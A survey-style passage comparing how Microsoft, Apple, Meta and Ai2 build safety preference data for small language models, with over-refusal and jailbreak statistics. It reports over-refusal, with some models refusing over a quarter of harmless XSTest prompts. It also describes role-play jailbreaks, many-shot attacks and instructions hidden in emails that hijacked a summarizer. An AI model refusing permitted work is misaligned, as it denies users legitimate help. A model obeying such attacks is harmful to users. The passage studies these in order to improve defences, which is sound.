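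Microsoft could have settled the question by setting some prompts aside before the first round. *Phi-3 Technical Report* comes closer to settling it for Phi-3.5-Vision, a related model that also accepts images, because it compares versions with and without safety training on two public tests and one internal test. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is safer, the score rose from 4.66 to 9.10 on VLGuard, from 3.56 to 5.44 on RTVLM, and from 7.06 to 8.16 on the internal test. These gains are large but uneven, and Microsoft had chosen the categories for its image training data partly by looking at such tests.

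### XSTest in numbers of prompts

Converted into numbers of prompts, Microsoft's refusal rates on XSTest are:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused (of 200) | Safe prompts refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 3 (1.5%) | 1 (0.4%) |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 150 (75%) | 58 (23.2%) |
| Phi-3-small (7B) | 193 (96.5%) | 66 (26.4%) |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 158 (79%) | 31 (12.4%) |
| Mistral 7B | 8 (4%) | 2 (0.8%) |
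| Gemma 7B | 191 (95.5%) | 54 (21.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 163 (81.5%) | 6 (2.4%) |

Phi-3-mini failed to refuse 50 of the unsafe prompts and refused 58 of the safe ones. Phi-3-small refused 43 more unsafe prompts and only 8 more safe ones. That is a good tradeoff for most purposes, although Phi-3-small still refused more than a quarter of the safe prompts, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

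Microsoft explains the results as a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, but that doesn't explain why Phi-3-mini did worse than Phi-3-medium and Llama 3 on both halves of the test. Microsoft also describes Llama 3 as slightly better than Phi-3-medium, which understates the difference. Phi-3-medium refused five times as many safe prompts as Llama 3 and five fewer unsafe prompts.

According to *Phi-3 Technical Report*, the two larger Phi-3 models went through the same red-teaming process and used the same safety datasets as Phi-3-mini, with slightly more samples. Yet Phi-3-small, the middle model, is by far the most cautious, so neither the data nor the size explains the pattern. Possible explanations include its different architecture, its more multilingual pretraining data, and Microsoft's choice of which version of each model to release. The same safety data can produce quite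 different refusal behavior, so developers can't assume that a recipe tuned on one model will suit another.

It is unclear why Phi-3 refuses so many safe prompts. Li and colleagues found that training on safe prompts that resemble harmful ones can halve over-refusal, but Microsoft doesn't say whether its in-house data included such prompts. The ordinary preference data presumably contained few alarming words and was evidently not enough to prevent over-refusal.

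### The simulated conversations

In Microsoft's internal tests, the user that GPT-4 simulates asks several times or supplies an excuse, for instance that the harmful text is for research. Microsoft reports five scenarios, and lower is better in all of them:

| Scenario | Phi-3-mini | Phi-3-small | Phi-3-medium | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers (average, 0–4) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 1.48 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
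| Protected third-party content (DR-1) | 24.0% | 25.3% | 25.1% | 24.0% | 56.2% | 38.3% | 37.3% |
| Continuing harmful text (DR-3) | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Summarizing harmful text (DR-3) | 10.0% | 11.0% | 11.2% | 14.4% | 22.3% | 10.3% | 8.2% |
| Jailbreak (DR-1) | 12.3% | 10.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.4% | 13.0% |

An ungrounded answer departs from the information in the prompt, which is a problem of accuracy rather than harmfulness. Protected content includes song lyrics and passages from books.

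The Phi-3 models beat Mistral 7B on every measure. Compared with Gemma and Llama 3, they reproduced less protected content and were less likely to continue harmful text. Llama 3 was best at declining to summarize harmful text. In the jailbreak scenario, the best Phi-3 model and Llama 3 were only about two percentage points apart.

Differences of that size may not be meaningful. Microsoft doesn't say how many conversations it ran, and its figures for one model vary between papers. For Phi-3.5-MoE, a later and larger model, *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives a defect rate of 10.5% for protected content, while Microsoft's safety paper gives 15.2%. The two papers may have used different versions of the model, or the simulated conversations may have gone differently. This much variation could change the ranking in the jailbreak scenario, but it is too small to explain the gap between Phi-3 and its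 competitors on protected content.

Phi-3-mini refused 150 of XSTest's unsafe prompts and Phi-2 only 3, but their jailbreak defect rates were 12.3% and 15.0%, and they reproduced protected content equally often. Safety training greatly increased refusals of direct harmful requests but made far less difference in the longer exchanges used to test jailbreaks and protected content. This may be partly because Phi-2, a weaker model, sometimes avoids harm by answering badly. The protected content result has a simpler explanation, which is that BeaverTails has no category for copyright.

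Microsoft also tested how well the models recognize harm in text written by others. On ToxiGen, a large collection of statements for detecting implicit hate speech, scores rose with model size, from 0.76 for Phi-3-mini to 0.86 for Phi-3-medium. Refusals on XSTest didn't follow that order, so a model that recognizes hateful text better isn't necessarily more likely to refuse. Another test measured fairness by checking whether an answer stays the same when only an attribute such as gender changes. Phi-3-small, the most cautious of the three Phi-3 models, had the lowest score of the six models tested, at 0.59 compared with 0.95 for Gemma.

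### Phi-3.5 and languages other than English

In August 2024, Microsoft followed Phi-3 with two multilingual models, Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3.5-MoE. This raised the question of whether a model that learned to refuse in English would also refuse in other languages.

Fluent speakers tested Phi-3.5-MoE by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Microsoft reports that the model usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in all four languages. It refused slightly more often in English, but did not produce significantly more harmful content in the other languages. It often refused in English when the request was in another language, which suggests that it had learned the refusals as English text. Role play over several turns worked as an attack in all four languages, and testers used it to get the model to write sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech.

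Automated tests showed larger differences. XSafety has about 2,800 malicious prompts in each language. Phi-3.5-mini refused between 86% and 88% of them in French, German and Spanish, but 69% in Chinese and 60% in Japanese. Mistral's 12-billion-parameter Nemo model showed much the same pattern, so the cause isn't specific to Microsoft's training method. The cause could be the small amount of Chinese and Japanese text in such models' training data, or the prompts and the judge, which was again GPT-4.

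### Phi-4 and the share of safety data

Microsoft used the same two public datasets, with the same kind of changes, for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024. This time it published the sizes of its DPO datasets. Phi-4 went through two rounds of DPO after SFT. The first used about 250,000 pairs, including 3,000 that concerned safety or taught the model to admit that it didn't know an answer. The second used about 842,000 pairs, including 44,000 of this kind. Safety data therefore made up at most 1.2% of the first round and 5.2% of the second.

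These shares are close to the roughly 3% that made a large difference in Bianchi and colleagues' SFT experiment. Microsoft had plenty of safety data and good reasons to use it, but still kept it to a small part of the mixture. Because Microsoft didn't vary the shares, we can't tell from them whether a smaller share would have failed or a larger one would have caused more over-refusal.

Phi-4's results in the simulated conversations were mixed. Its defect rate in the jailbreak scenario was 7.3%, compared with 11.1% for Phi-3-medium, a model of the same size. It also reproduced protected content half as often as Phi-3-medium. But it continued harmful text in 3.6% of cases, more than Phi-3-medium (1.0%) and even Phi-2 (2.9%). GPT-4o had replaced GPT-4 as the simulated user and judge, which may explain part of these changes.

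The red team spent two weeks on Phi-4 and found that it behaved much like Phi-3, apart from several risky behaviors that Microsoft then addressed with more safety training. These new faults appeared even though earlier rounds had already produced a good deal of safety data.

### Phi-4-mini and machine translation

Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion parameters, like Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes its safety training as almost identical to Phi-3's. The main change was that Microsoft used GPT-4o-mini to translate the safety data into all of its highest-priority languages and to verify the translations. In the invented example, the model would now also be trained on the request for a dishonest parking appeal in German or Japanese, with a translation of GPT-4's refusal.

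Microsoft also changed how it tests for harmful content. GPT-4o now simulates hostile conversations about violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate, and any response with harmful content counts as a defect. The defect rates are therefore not comparable with the ones for Phi-3, but Microsoft tested Phi-3.5-mini again in the same way:

| | Phi-4-mini | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
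| Average defect rate, no jailbreak | 3.75% | 4% | 5% | 4.25% |
| Average defect rate, known jailbreaks | 1.25% | 7.5% | 8% | 14% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts refused | 93.5% | 87% | 92.5% | 92% |
| XSTest, safe prompts refused | 20.8% | 21.2% | 15.6% | 25.6% |

Without jailbreaks, the four models were about equally safe. Jailbreaks made three of them more harmful and Phi-4-mini less harmful. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* explains this as the model detecting the jailbreak and becoming more careful. If so, the 1.25% may not carry over to new attacks. The test used known jailbreaks, whose wording a model can learn to recognize, and a new one might produce a result closer to 3.75%, or a worse one. The model may also refuse harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, such as an elaborate role-playing game. XSTest hardly tests for this because its prompts are single sentences.

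On XSTest, Phi-4-mini refused 187 of the 200 unsafe prompts and 52 of the 250 safe ones. Phi-3.5-mini refused 174 unsafe and 53 safe prompts, and Phi-3-mini, in Microsoft's earlier test, refused 150 and 58. In about a year, models of the same size came to refuse 37 more unsafe prompts without refusing more safe ones, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between the two. Over-refusal barely fell, though. Llama 3.2 3B refused almost as many unsafe prompts as Phi-4-mini and 13 fewer safe ones, so a small model can over-refuse less than Phi-4-mini does.

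The results by language suggest that the translation worked:

| Language | Phi-4-mini | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| English | 3.75% | 4% |
| Italian | 2.25% | 6.25% |
| Spanish | 3% | 6.25% |
| German | 3.25% | 6.75% |
| French | 3.25% | 6% |
| Portuguese | 4.5% | 6% |
| Japanese | 5% | 6.75% |
| Chinese | 6.25% | 8.5% |
| Average | 3.91% | 6.31% |

*(average defect rates without jailbreaks)*

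Phi-3.5-mini was safest in English and clearly worse in every other language. Its average rate across the other seven languages was 2.6 percentage points above its English rate. For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 0.2 points. The English rate hardly changed between the two models, so a general improvement in safety can't explain the gain in the other languages. The translated data is the most likely cause, but Microsoft didn't train a version without it, and pretraining also changed, with a larger vocabulary and better filtering of multilingual text.

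The gain was smallest in Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese. In Chinese, Phi-4-mini still produced harmful content nearly three times as often as in Italian. GPT-4o-mini, which did the translating, produced harmful content at rates of 4.5% in Chinese and 3% in Japanese, so the languages aren't inherently unsafe. Small models may have too little capacity for languages that are rare in their training text.

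Translation has limits that these numbers don't measure. A translated dataset contains requests that English speakers thought of, so it lacks the slurs, scams and political topics specific to another country. Harmless requests that look harmful often depend on a word with a double meaning, such as "kill", which may disappear in translation. We also don't know how often Phi-4-mini refuses harmless requests in other languages, since XSTest is in English.

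Human testers also found that Phi-4-Multimodal, which adds images and speech to Phi-4-mini, was susceptible to persuasion, mostly in French and Italian. This weakness did not stand out in automated tests, where the model's defect rates in French (5%) and Italian (4.75%) were close to its average. For speech training, Microsoft converted the text safety data to audio with a synthetic voice. A single dialogue can thus become training data in several languages, as both text and speech, but no one has checked whether the original labels would still be right in each version.

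### Phi-4-reasoning and written guidelines

Phi-4-reasoning, released in April 2025, is a reasoning model built on Phi-4. In *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) describe a different way to make its safety data. They collected safety prompts, some from Phi-4's data, attached detailed written guidelines to each one, and had OpenAI's o3-mini write the reasoning and the answer. Before training, they removed the guidelines from the prompts so that the model would learn to follow them without seeing them.

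In the parking example, o3-mini would read the request together with rules about honesty and sensitive topics, reason about them, and offer an honest appeal. Phi-4-reasoning would be trained on only the request, the reasoning and the offer. This stage uses SFT alone, so it has no rejected responses. The more advanced version, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, adds reinforcement learning, but only on mathematics.

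This method ties the training data much more closely to a written policy than the Phi-3 recipe does. Under the older recipe, what counted as a good response depended largely on GPT-4's tendencies and the red team's findings. Now a developer can change the guidelines, regenerate the responses and retrain. However, the guidelines, which cover topics such as security, disclaimers and respectful engagement, seem to focus more on how to answer than on which harms to avoid.

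As a side effect of the method, Phi-4-reasoning tends to repeat versions of the guidelines in its reasoning, even though they were never in its training prompts. Abdin and colleagues trained it not to reveal them in the answer, but anyone who downloads and runs the model can read the reasoning. An attacker might learn from it which rules to get around.

Abdin and colleagues report that Phi-4-reasoning did slightly worse than Phi-4 in Microsoft's automated safety tests, which cover jailbreaks, harmful content and leaks of protected material. On ToxiGen, Phi-4-reasoning recognized 86.7% of toxic statements, up from 72.6% for Phi-4, but its accuracy on neutral statements fell from 90.0% to 84.7%. The scores from the automated tests are also less certain than those for earlier models because, as Abdin and colleagues point out, judge models aren't built for long reasoning, in which a model may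 restate a harmful request or consider a hypothetical before declining. They acknowledge that they still need tests of ordinary, harmless use.

Microsoft applied the same reasoning training to Phi-4 and to a version from before its post-training. The two resulting models reasoned about equally well, but the one that started from the finished Phi-4 was slightly safer, which suggests that the earlier safety training survived. A developer who adds new abilities to a small model should therefore probably start from the safety-trained version and test it again afterward.

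### Newer models

The Phi series continued into 2026 with a 15-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. According to *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026), the model's safety training still uses public data, but the datasets named in the report are newer or more specialized: WildGuard, VLGuard, Think-in-Safety and Hateful Memes. They cover refusals of harmful requests, hateful images, and safe reasoning in response to adversarial prompts.

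Microsoft has begun to replace Phi in its own products. In November 2026, it replaced Phi-4-mini as the built-in language model of its Edge browser with Aion Instruct, a model with 2.3 billion parameters and downloadable weights (Faisal, *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*, 2026). Websites can send prompts to Aion directly on the visitor's computer. Aion will also replace Phi Silica in Windows, according to the Taiwanese news report *微軟Windows本機AI將換新模型 參數減少近4成、輸入容量增至9倍* (自由時報, 2026). The defect and refusal rates of Phi-4-mini therefore no longer describe the model that ships with Edge.

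## Apple and Meta and their own preference data

Apple and Meta worked with outside vendors to produce their own safety data, whereas Microsoft began with conversations that other organizations had collected and rewrote the parts it couldn't use. Producing new data costs more, but it lets a company write its rules before anyone labels a response.

### Apple's taxonomy and its policies for each feature

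*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes two language models behind the AI features in Apple's products. AFM-on-device has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's phone or computer, while the larger AFM-server runs in data centers. Apple applies the same safety taxonomy to both, with 12 categories divided into 51 subcategories. Apple gives examples, such as illegal activities, graphic violence and adult sexual material, but not the full list.

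The taxonomy identifies sensitive content, and each feature has its own policy for handling it. Features that work as tools may be more permissive. For example, a proofreading feature could correct the grammar in a murder scene, but a feature that generates text should not add gore that nobody requested. Apple always blocks some categories, such as illegal content, and tries to take special care with others, such as self-harm. BeaverTails can't capture these differences between features because it gives a response the same safety label whatever the product.

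Apple applies these policies by adding safety data when it trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialize the shared model for one feature. Guardrail models also check inputs and outputs while a feature is running.

Apple uses the taxonomy for collecting data, training, testing and red teaming. Each red teamer receives a category and one or more methods of attack, has a fixed number of turns to get a response in that category, and then rates how harmful it is. Using the same categories throughout makes it easier to notice a neglected one than in Microsoft's process, where the red team's categories didn't necessarily match those of the training data. A harm missing from the taxonomy could be missing from both training and tests, so Apple also has red teamers look for harmful responses that no policy covers yet.

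Willison (2024) quotes another list, from an Apple image-filtering prompt. It names 12 unsafe categories, including drugs, weapons and "offensive words", but nothing shows that these are the 12 categories of the taxonomy.

### Ratings, grades and rewrites

More than 10% of the training data in Apple's post-training is adversarial or concerns safety or sensitive topics. It includes labels for the category of harm, preference ratings and responses rewritten by annotators. Apple publishes no examples, so this record is invented:

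| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A user wants a reference letter from a landlord who doesn't exist. |
| Response A | Writes the letter |
| Response B | "I can't discuss housing." |
| Category | Illegal activities |
| Preference | B is slightly better than A |
| Separate grades | A follows the instruction but is harmful; B is harmless but doesn't follow the instruction |
| Rewrite | Declines to invent a landlord and offers a letter explaining that the user is renting for the first time |

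If it had only a preference label, this pair would have the same flaw as many in the HH dataset, where the chosen response is merely the less harmful of the two. The grades record what is wrong with each response, and the rewrite is a response that a model can safely imitate in SFT.

Annotators choose among four strengths of preference, from "negligibly better" to "significantly better". Bai and colleagues dropped their weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. Apple instead trains its reward model to predict a higher probability for a stronger preference. A loss of this kind can be written as:

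$$\mathcal{L} = -t \log \sigma(g) - (1-t) \log \sigma(-g)$$

Here $g$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $t$ is the target probability for the stated preference strength. The loss is smallest when $\sigma(g) = t$. If the targets were 0.95 for a significant preference and 0.65 for a negligible one, the reward model would learn gaps of about 2.9 and 0.6. A response that helps someone commit a serious crime could therefore lose far more reward than a slightly rude one. Apple reports that this worked better than the method in Llama 2, which also uses preference strength. It also reports that adding the separate grades made the reward model more accurate.

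Apple's 10% share is larger than the roughly 3% that made a clear difference for Bianchi and colleagues, and about twice the largest share in Phi-4's DPO data. But it covers sensitive topics as well as harmful requests, and Apple doesn't say whether it counts examples or words. Apple also doesn't describe testing other shares, so its choice of 10% doesn't establish how much a small model needs.

### What the phone model learns from other models

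Apple collects preferences in rounds. In each round, annotators compare responses from a "committee" of its best recent models, trained with several methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning. Apple then updates the reward model and uses it to pick the best committee response to each prompt. Apple trained the final on-device model on more than a million of these responses.

Apple found that careful work on data quality matters most for larger models, while small ones improve greatly with more prompts. This concerns general quality, so it doesn't contradict Bianchi and colleagues' result that a few hundred examples can teach a model to refuse. Apple doesn't report whether the 10% share also applied to the committee's responses. If it did, the on-device model would have seen over 100,000 responses related to safety or sensitive topics.

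A fault in the summarization feature shows why a larger teacher can help. When a message contained a question or an instruction, AFM-on-device tended to answer or obey it instead of summarizing the message, which an attacker could exploit by hiding instructions in an email. AFM-server didn't have this fault, so Apple collected many such messages, had AFM-server summarize them, and added the summaries to the small model's training data.

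### A violation rate of 7.5%

To test safety, Apple wrote or collected more than a thousand adversarial prompts, and human graders judged whether each response violated its policy:

| Model | Parameters | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| AFM-on-device | About 3 billion | 7.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 7 billion | 13.6% |
| Gemma 2B | 2 billion | 13.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 21.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 24.4% |
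| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 51.3% |

With a thousand prompts, chance can't explain the gap between Apple's model and the next best. Apple's larger model, AFM-server, had a rate of 6.3%, so the small model was nearly as safe on this test. Apple had also removed prompts that consistently produced little harm across versions of its own model, which should make the test harder for Apple than a random set of prompts.

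The comparison still favors Apple in another way, because Apple's policy defines what counts as a violation. Only Apple had trained its model to follow that policy. The test covers sensitive topics and factual accuracy as well as harmful content, so a competitor's model could score badly for taking a political position or getting a fact wrong without giving anyone dangerous help.

The bigger omission is an over-refusal rate. Four of the models in the table also appear in Microsoft's XSTest results, where they rank in the same order by how many unsafe prompts they refuse. Gemma 7B, the best of the four, also refused more than a fifth of the safe prompts. AFM-on-device's low violation rate might likewise be partly due to excessive caution. Depending on the competitor, Apple's graders preferred AFM-on-device's response on 43% to 71% of the safety prompts and the competitor's on 6% to 16%. This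 is some evidence against crude refusals, but the prompts were adversarial, so it doesn't show how the model treats harmless requests that look dangerous.

It is also unclear how well the result describes the model on people's phones. Apple compressed that model to an average of 3.7 bits per weight and trained an adapter to recover the lost quality. Apple ran its general evaluations after post-training on the uncompressed model, and it doesn't say which version it used for the safety test.

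### Apple's later models

By its next generation of models, Apple (2025) had reorganized the taxonomy into 6 categories and 58 subcategories. It again published only examples, so outsiders can't tell which harms it added, merged or removed. Apple describes human and automatic safety tests but gives no violation rates.

According to the 2025 report, graders disagreed on about 20% to 30% of the preference data, usually because a prompt was subjective, difficult or obscure. Apple therefore trained a second reward model just to choose prompts. From each group of similar prompts, it picked those where the preferences best fitted the separate ratings of helpfulness. This improved several measures of general quality, with a 7% gain on AlpacaEval.

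Choosing prompts with consistent labels could weaken safety training, a risk Apple doesn't discuss. People are likely to disagree about prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so this selection may remove some that would teach a model where that boundary lies. Separate safety data could make up for this.

The on-device model now used 2 bits per weight. After compression and the repairs meant to offset its damage, the model's score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 85.1 to 82.3 on instruction following. Apple published no such comparison for safety, although compression can damage learned refusals.

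The third generation, which Apple built in collaboration with Google, followed in June 2026. Its standard on-device model, AFM 3 Core, still has 3 billion parameters. The announcement mentions safety training in many languages, guardrail models for particular languages and "significant progress" in following Apple's principles. It gives no safety figures and leaves more evaluations to a future technical report.

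### Meta's borderline prompts

Meta describes the safety training of its 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta's safety tests draw heavily on a public taxonomy from MLCommons, an organization that develops standard AI tests. The taxonomy's categories include several types of crime, defamation, privacy violations and sexual content, according to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026).

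For each category, Meta collected two kinds of prompts. Adversarial prompts are meant to elicit harmful responses, either directly or with a jailbreak. Borderline prompts closely resemble adversarial ones but have a safe and useful answer. In Meta's example, a user asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

XSTest uses borderline prompts to detect over-refusal, but Meta also trains on them. One of Meta's adversarial prompts asks how to hack voting machines to help a candidate. A suitable borderline prompt might ask how officials check voting machines for tampering. Both involve election interference, so a model trained on both can't succeed by refusing based on the topic alone.

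Meta measures success by the violation rate, which is the share of responses that break its safety policy, and the "false refusal rate", which is its term for the over-refusal rate. Its internal tests contain more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

Most of the training data came from people working for Meta's vendors. Meta found that data quality mattered more than quantity, and that human data was prone to errors where the policy made fine distinctions. It built AI tools to help check annotations. It also generated more attacks automatically, partly by altering existing prompts.

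Meta also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and rewrote older examples to match it. Tone may also affect how often a model refuses, since Kim and Kim found that stock apologies in the training data cause much over-refusal. Meta reports that the wording of its refusals improved, but not whether the new wording changed the refusal rate.

### From SFT to DPO

In SFT, Meta mixes safety data with all its helpfulness data instead of training on safety separately. It uses a higher ratio of borderline to adversarial prompts in harder risk areas. Meta reports that balancing the two kinds of prompts made SFT highly effective, which fits Li and colleagues' finding that harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones can halve over-refusal.

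Some of Meta's SFT examples train its models to respond safely even when a long prompt contains many demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Meta reports that this neutralized attacks with as many as 256 demonstrations, with little or no effect on over-refusal.

DPO then trains on preference pairs built from both kinds of prompts. For an adversarial prompt, the chosen response would be a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer. For a borderline prompt, the natural pair has a useful answer chosen over a needless refusal. The borderline pairs penalize over-refusal directly, which pairs built only from harmful prompts can't do.

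Meta found it particularly effective to make the two responses nearly orthogonal in an embedding space. An embedding represents a text as a vector $v$, and the similarity of two texts is often measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

$$\cos(v_w, v_l) = \frac{v_w \cdot v_l}{\lVert v_w \rVert \, \lVert v_l \rVert}$$

Orthogonal vectors have a cosine of 0, so the chosen and rejected responses should have little in common. Meta doesn't explain why this helps, but the DPO loss suggests a reason. The training signal from a pair depends on the difference between two gradients:

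$$\nabla m = \beta \, \big[ \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big]$$

If two paired refusals differ by only a few words, their gradients will largely cancel, and the remaining gradient will mostly reflect those words. Pairing a refusal with a full answer gives a much clearer signal about whether to comply.

Meta found that safety knowledge didn't transfer readily from English to other languages and that some languages needed more of their own data than others, so it collected safety data for each. Microsoft instead used machine translation for Phi-4-mini.

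### Safety data at 8 and 70 billion parameters

Meta also tested whether models of different sizes need different mixtures of safety and helpfulness data in SFT. It trained 8- and 70-billion-parameter models on various mixtures and measured the violation and over-refusal rates for each. The 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data to become about as safe as the 70-billion-parameter ones, and they had a worse balance between violations and over-refusal.

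Meta presents the individual results only as points on a scatterplot. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't state the violation rates, the false refusal rates or the share of safety data in each mixture, so a developer can't learn from it whether a small model needs a tenth more safety data or three times as much. This invented example illustrates the two findings:

| Model | Share of safety data | Violation rate | Over-refusal rate |
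|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Small, same mixture | 5% | 12% | 6% |
| Small, more safety data | 12% | 5% | 11% |

*(all numbers are invented)*

More safety data makes the small model as safe as the large one, but the small model then refuses almost three times as many harmless prompts. A developer who compared only violation rates would miss this increase in refusals.

Meta attributes the difference to capacity and suggests that larger models are better at telling adversarial prompts from borderline ones. A small model might depend more on superficial cues such as the word "steal". Extra safety data would then make it refuse more prompts containing those cues, whether harmful or harmless. This would explain both findings, but Meta doesn't report testing it.

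Other results only partly support this. Bai and colleagues found that small reward models had more trouble learning helpfulness and harmlessness together. But in *Llama 2* (2023), the share of toxic text fell to effectively 0% for chat models of every size. Size may therefore matter mainly when harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart. The Phi-3 results are harder to explain by size alone, because the middle-sized of the three models was the most cautious. Larger models can also be worse in some respects. Llama 3 405B complied with 10.4% of malicious requests in a code execution test, compared with 3.8% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

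Small models may instead recognize harmful requests well enough but need more examples before they reliably act on that recognition. Researchers could check this by asking models of both sizes to classify borderline prompts as well as answer them. If the small model correctly classified a prompt as harmless and still refused it, better recognition wouldn't fix the problem. Researchers could also test models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, since two sizes are too few to predict how much safety data a phone model needs.

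Meta did act on the result. It found that size also affected learning in DPO and chose different safety mixtures for different models.

### What Llama 3.2 inherits

Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, includes text models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* model card, the assistant versions went through SFT and RLHF for helpfulness and safety. During pretraining, Meta also trained both models to match predictions from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. These predictions contain more information than a single correct next word, so training on them passes on knowledge and language ability efficiently, but small models still need safety training suited to their size.

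Microsoft's tests suggest that the balance remained harder to achieve in smaller models. Llama 3.2 3B refused more of XSTest's unsafe prompts than Llama 3 8B did, but it also refused more than six times as many of the safe ones. This fits Meta's finding, but the models come from different releases, and Meta may have chosen a more cautious mixture for the smaller one.

Meta also released compressed versions for phones. On its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page, Meta states that these versions have the same levels of trust and safety as other Llama models because it trained and evaluated them with its own data and frameworks. This description of how Meta made them is weaker evidence than refusal rates before and after compression would be.

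Wiro, a site that offers AI models, notes that Meta recommends additional safeguards alongside the small models and suggests the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 where resources are limited.

### What outsiders can check

Neither company has released its safety preference data, so nobody can audit it as Chehbouni and colleagues audited the HH dataset. What they disclosed otherwise differs:

| | Apple | Meta |
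|---|---|---|
| List of harms | Number of categories and some examples | Tests based heavily on a public taxonomy |
| Share of safety data | Over 10% in 2024 | Not stated |
| Safety results for small models | Violation rate of 7.5% in 2024 | Scatterplot for experimental 8B mixtures |
| Over-refusal by small models | No rate published | Same scatterplot |
| Competitors in safety tests | Named | Anonymous |
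| Access to the model | Through Apple's software | Downloadable weights |

The main safety results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* are for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce them because the tests are internal, and says this is why it doesn't name the competitors. But anyone can download the small Llama models and run other tests on them, which makes up for much of the missing information about their behavior.

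Apple's on-device model was closed to such tests until 2025, when Apple gave app developers access. The security company CyCraft soon examined it, and its *A First Look* reports strong results on both fixed and adversarial tests, but also possible weaknesses when requests use technical language. Developers reach the model through software with built-in guardrails, so such tests may measure the whole system, which makes it harder to tell what preference training achieved.

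Even results on public tests can be hard to reproduce. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that, with five worked examples in the prompt, Apple's server model scored noticeably lower on a knowledge test than in Apple's published results. Asking the model to reason step by step without examples gave scores closer to Apple's. Apple hadn't disclosed how it prompted the model, so the researchers could only suspect that differences in setup explained the gap.

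## Ai2's open pipeline and the preference data that weakened refusals

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its post-training data, its code, and a copy of each model after every stage of training. This lets outsiders check what its preference pairs did to its models, which they can't do for Apple, Meta or Microsoft. Researchers have used this material to show that SFT made Ai2's small models refuse most harmful requests, but the DPO stage that followed undid part of that, a fault that a developer could easily miss.

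### Safety data in supervised fine-tuning

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe for turning Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants in three training stages: SFT, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, the model earns a reward only when a program confirms that it solved a math problem or obeyed a precise instruction.

The SFT data contains about 939,000 prompts, and 11.8% of them come from three safety sets:

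| Safety set | Prompts in SFT | Content |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | Requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil, because they are unsafe, incomplete or impossible to answer, with harmless prompts for contrast |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | Synthetic prompts, direct and disguised, both harmful and harmless |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | Synthetic prompts, real conversations and examples written by annotators |

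Where a weaker model had written the original responses, as in WildGuardMix, GPT-4o wrote new ones. Microsoft repaired public data for Phi-3 in much the same way.

To measure what the safety sets contribute, Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model without them. Its average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores barely changed (MMLU, a knowledge test, went from 62.1 to 62.0). Bianchi and colleagues had also found that safety examples in SFT caused almost no loss of general ability. The contrasting prompts, such as those in CoCoNot, helped prevent over-refusal.

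### How GPT-4o picks the better response

Ai2 builds its preference pairs without human annotators, in three steps:

1. It selects prompts, some from the SFT data and some new.
2. For each prompt, it draws four models at random from a pool and collects their responses. Some pairs also include a response from the Tülu model in training.
3. GPT-4o rates each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average becomes the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response becomes the rejected one.

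The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 such pairs. None of the four ratings concerns harm, and a refusal does badly on some of them. The instruction-following guideline reserves 5 for full compliance and gives 1 to a response that ignores the task. The honesty guideline gives 3 to a response that declines to answer. Suppose a user asks for a fake review that accuses a restaurant of food poisoning (the grades are invented):

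| Aspect | Response A refuses | Response B writes the review |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2 | 4 |
| Instruction-following | 1 | 5 |
| Honesty | 3 | 3 |
| Truthfulness | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 2.75 | 3.5 |

The fake review becomes the chosen response, and the refusal may become the rejected one. DPO then makes the model less likely to refuse such requests, even though SFT had trained it to refuse them.

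Adding harmlessness as a fifth rating wouldn't reliably solve the problem. If the refusal scored 5 for harmlessness and the review scored 1, the refusal would win by only 3.2 to 3.0. If the review had also earned a 4 for truthfulness, it would win again, by 3.4 to 3.2. SafeDPO and BSO instead use a safety label that overrides the helpfulness ranking, so high ratings for other qualities can't outweigh harm.

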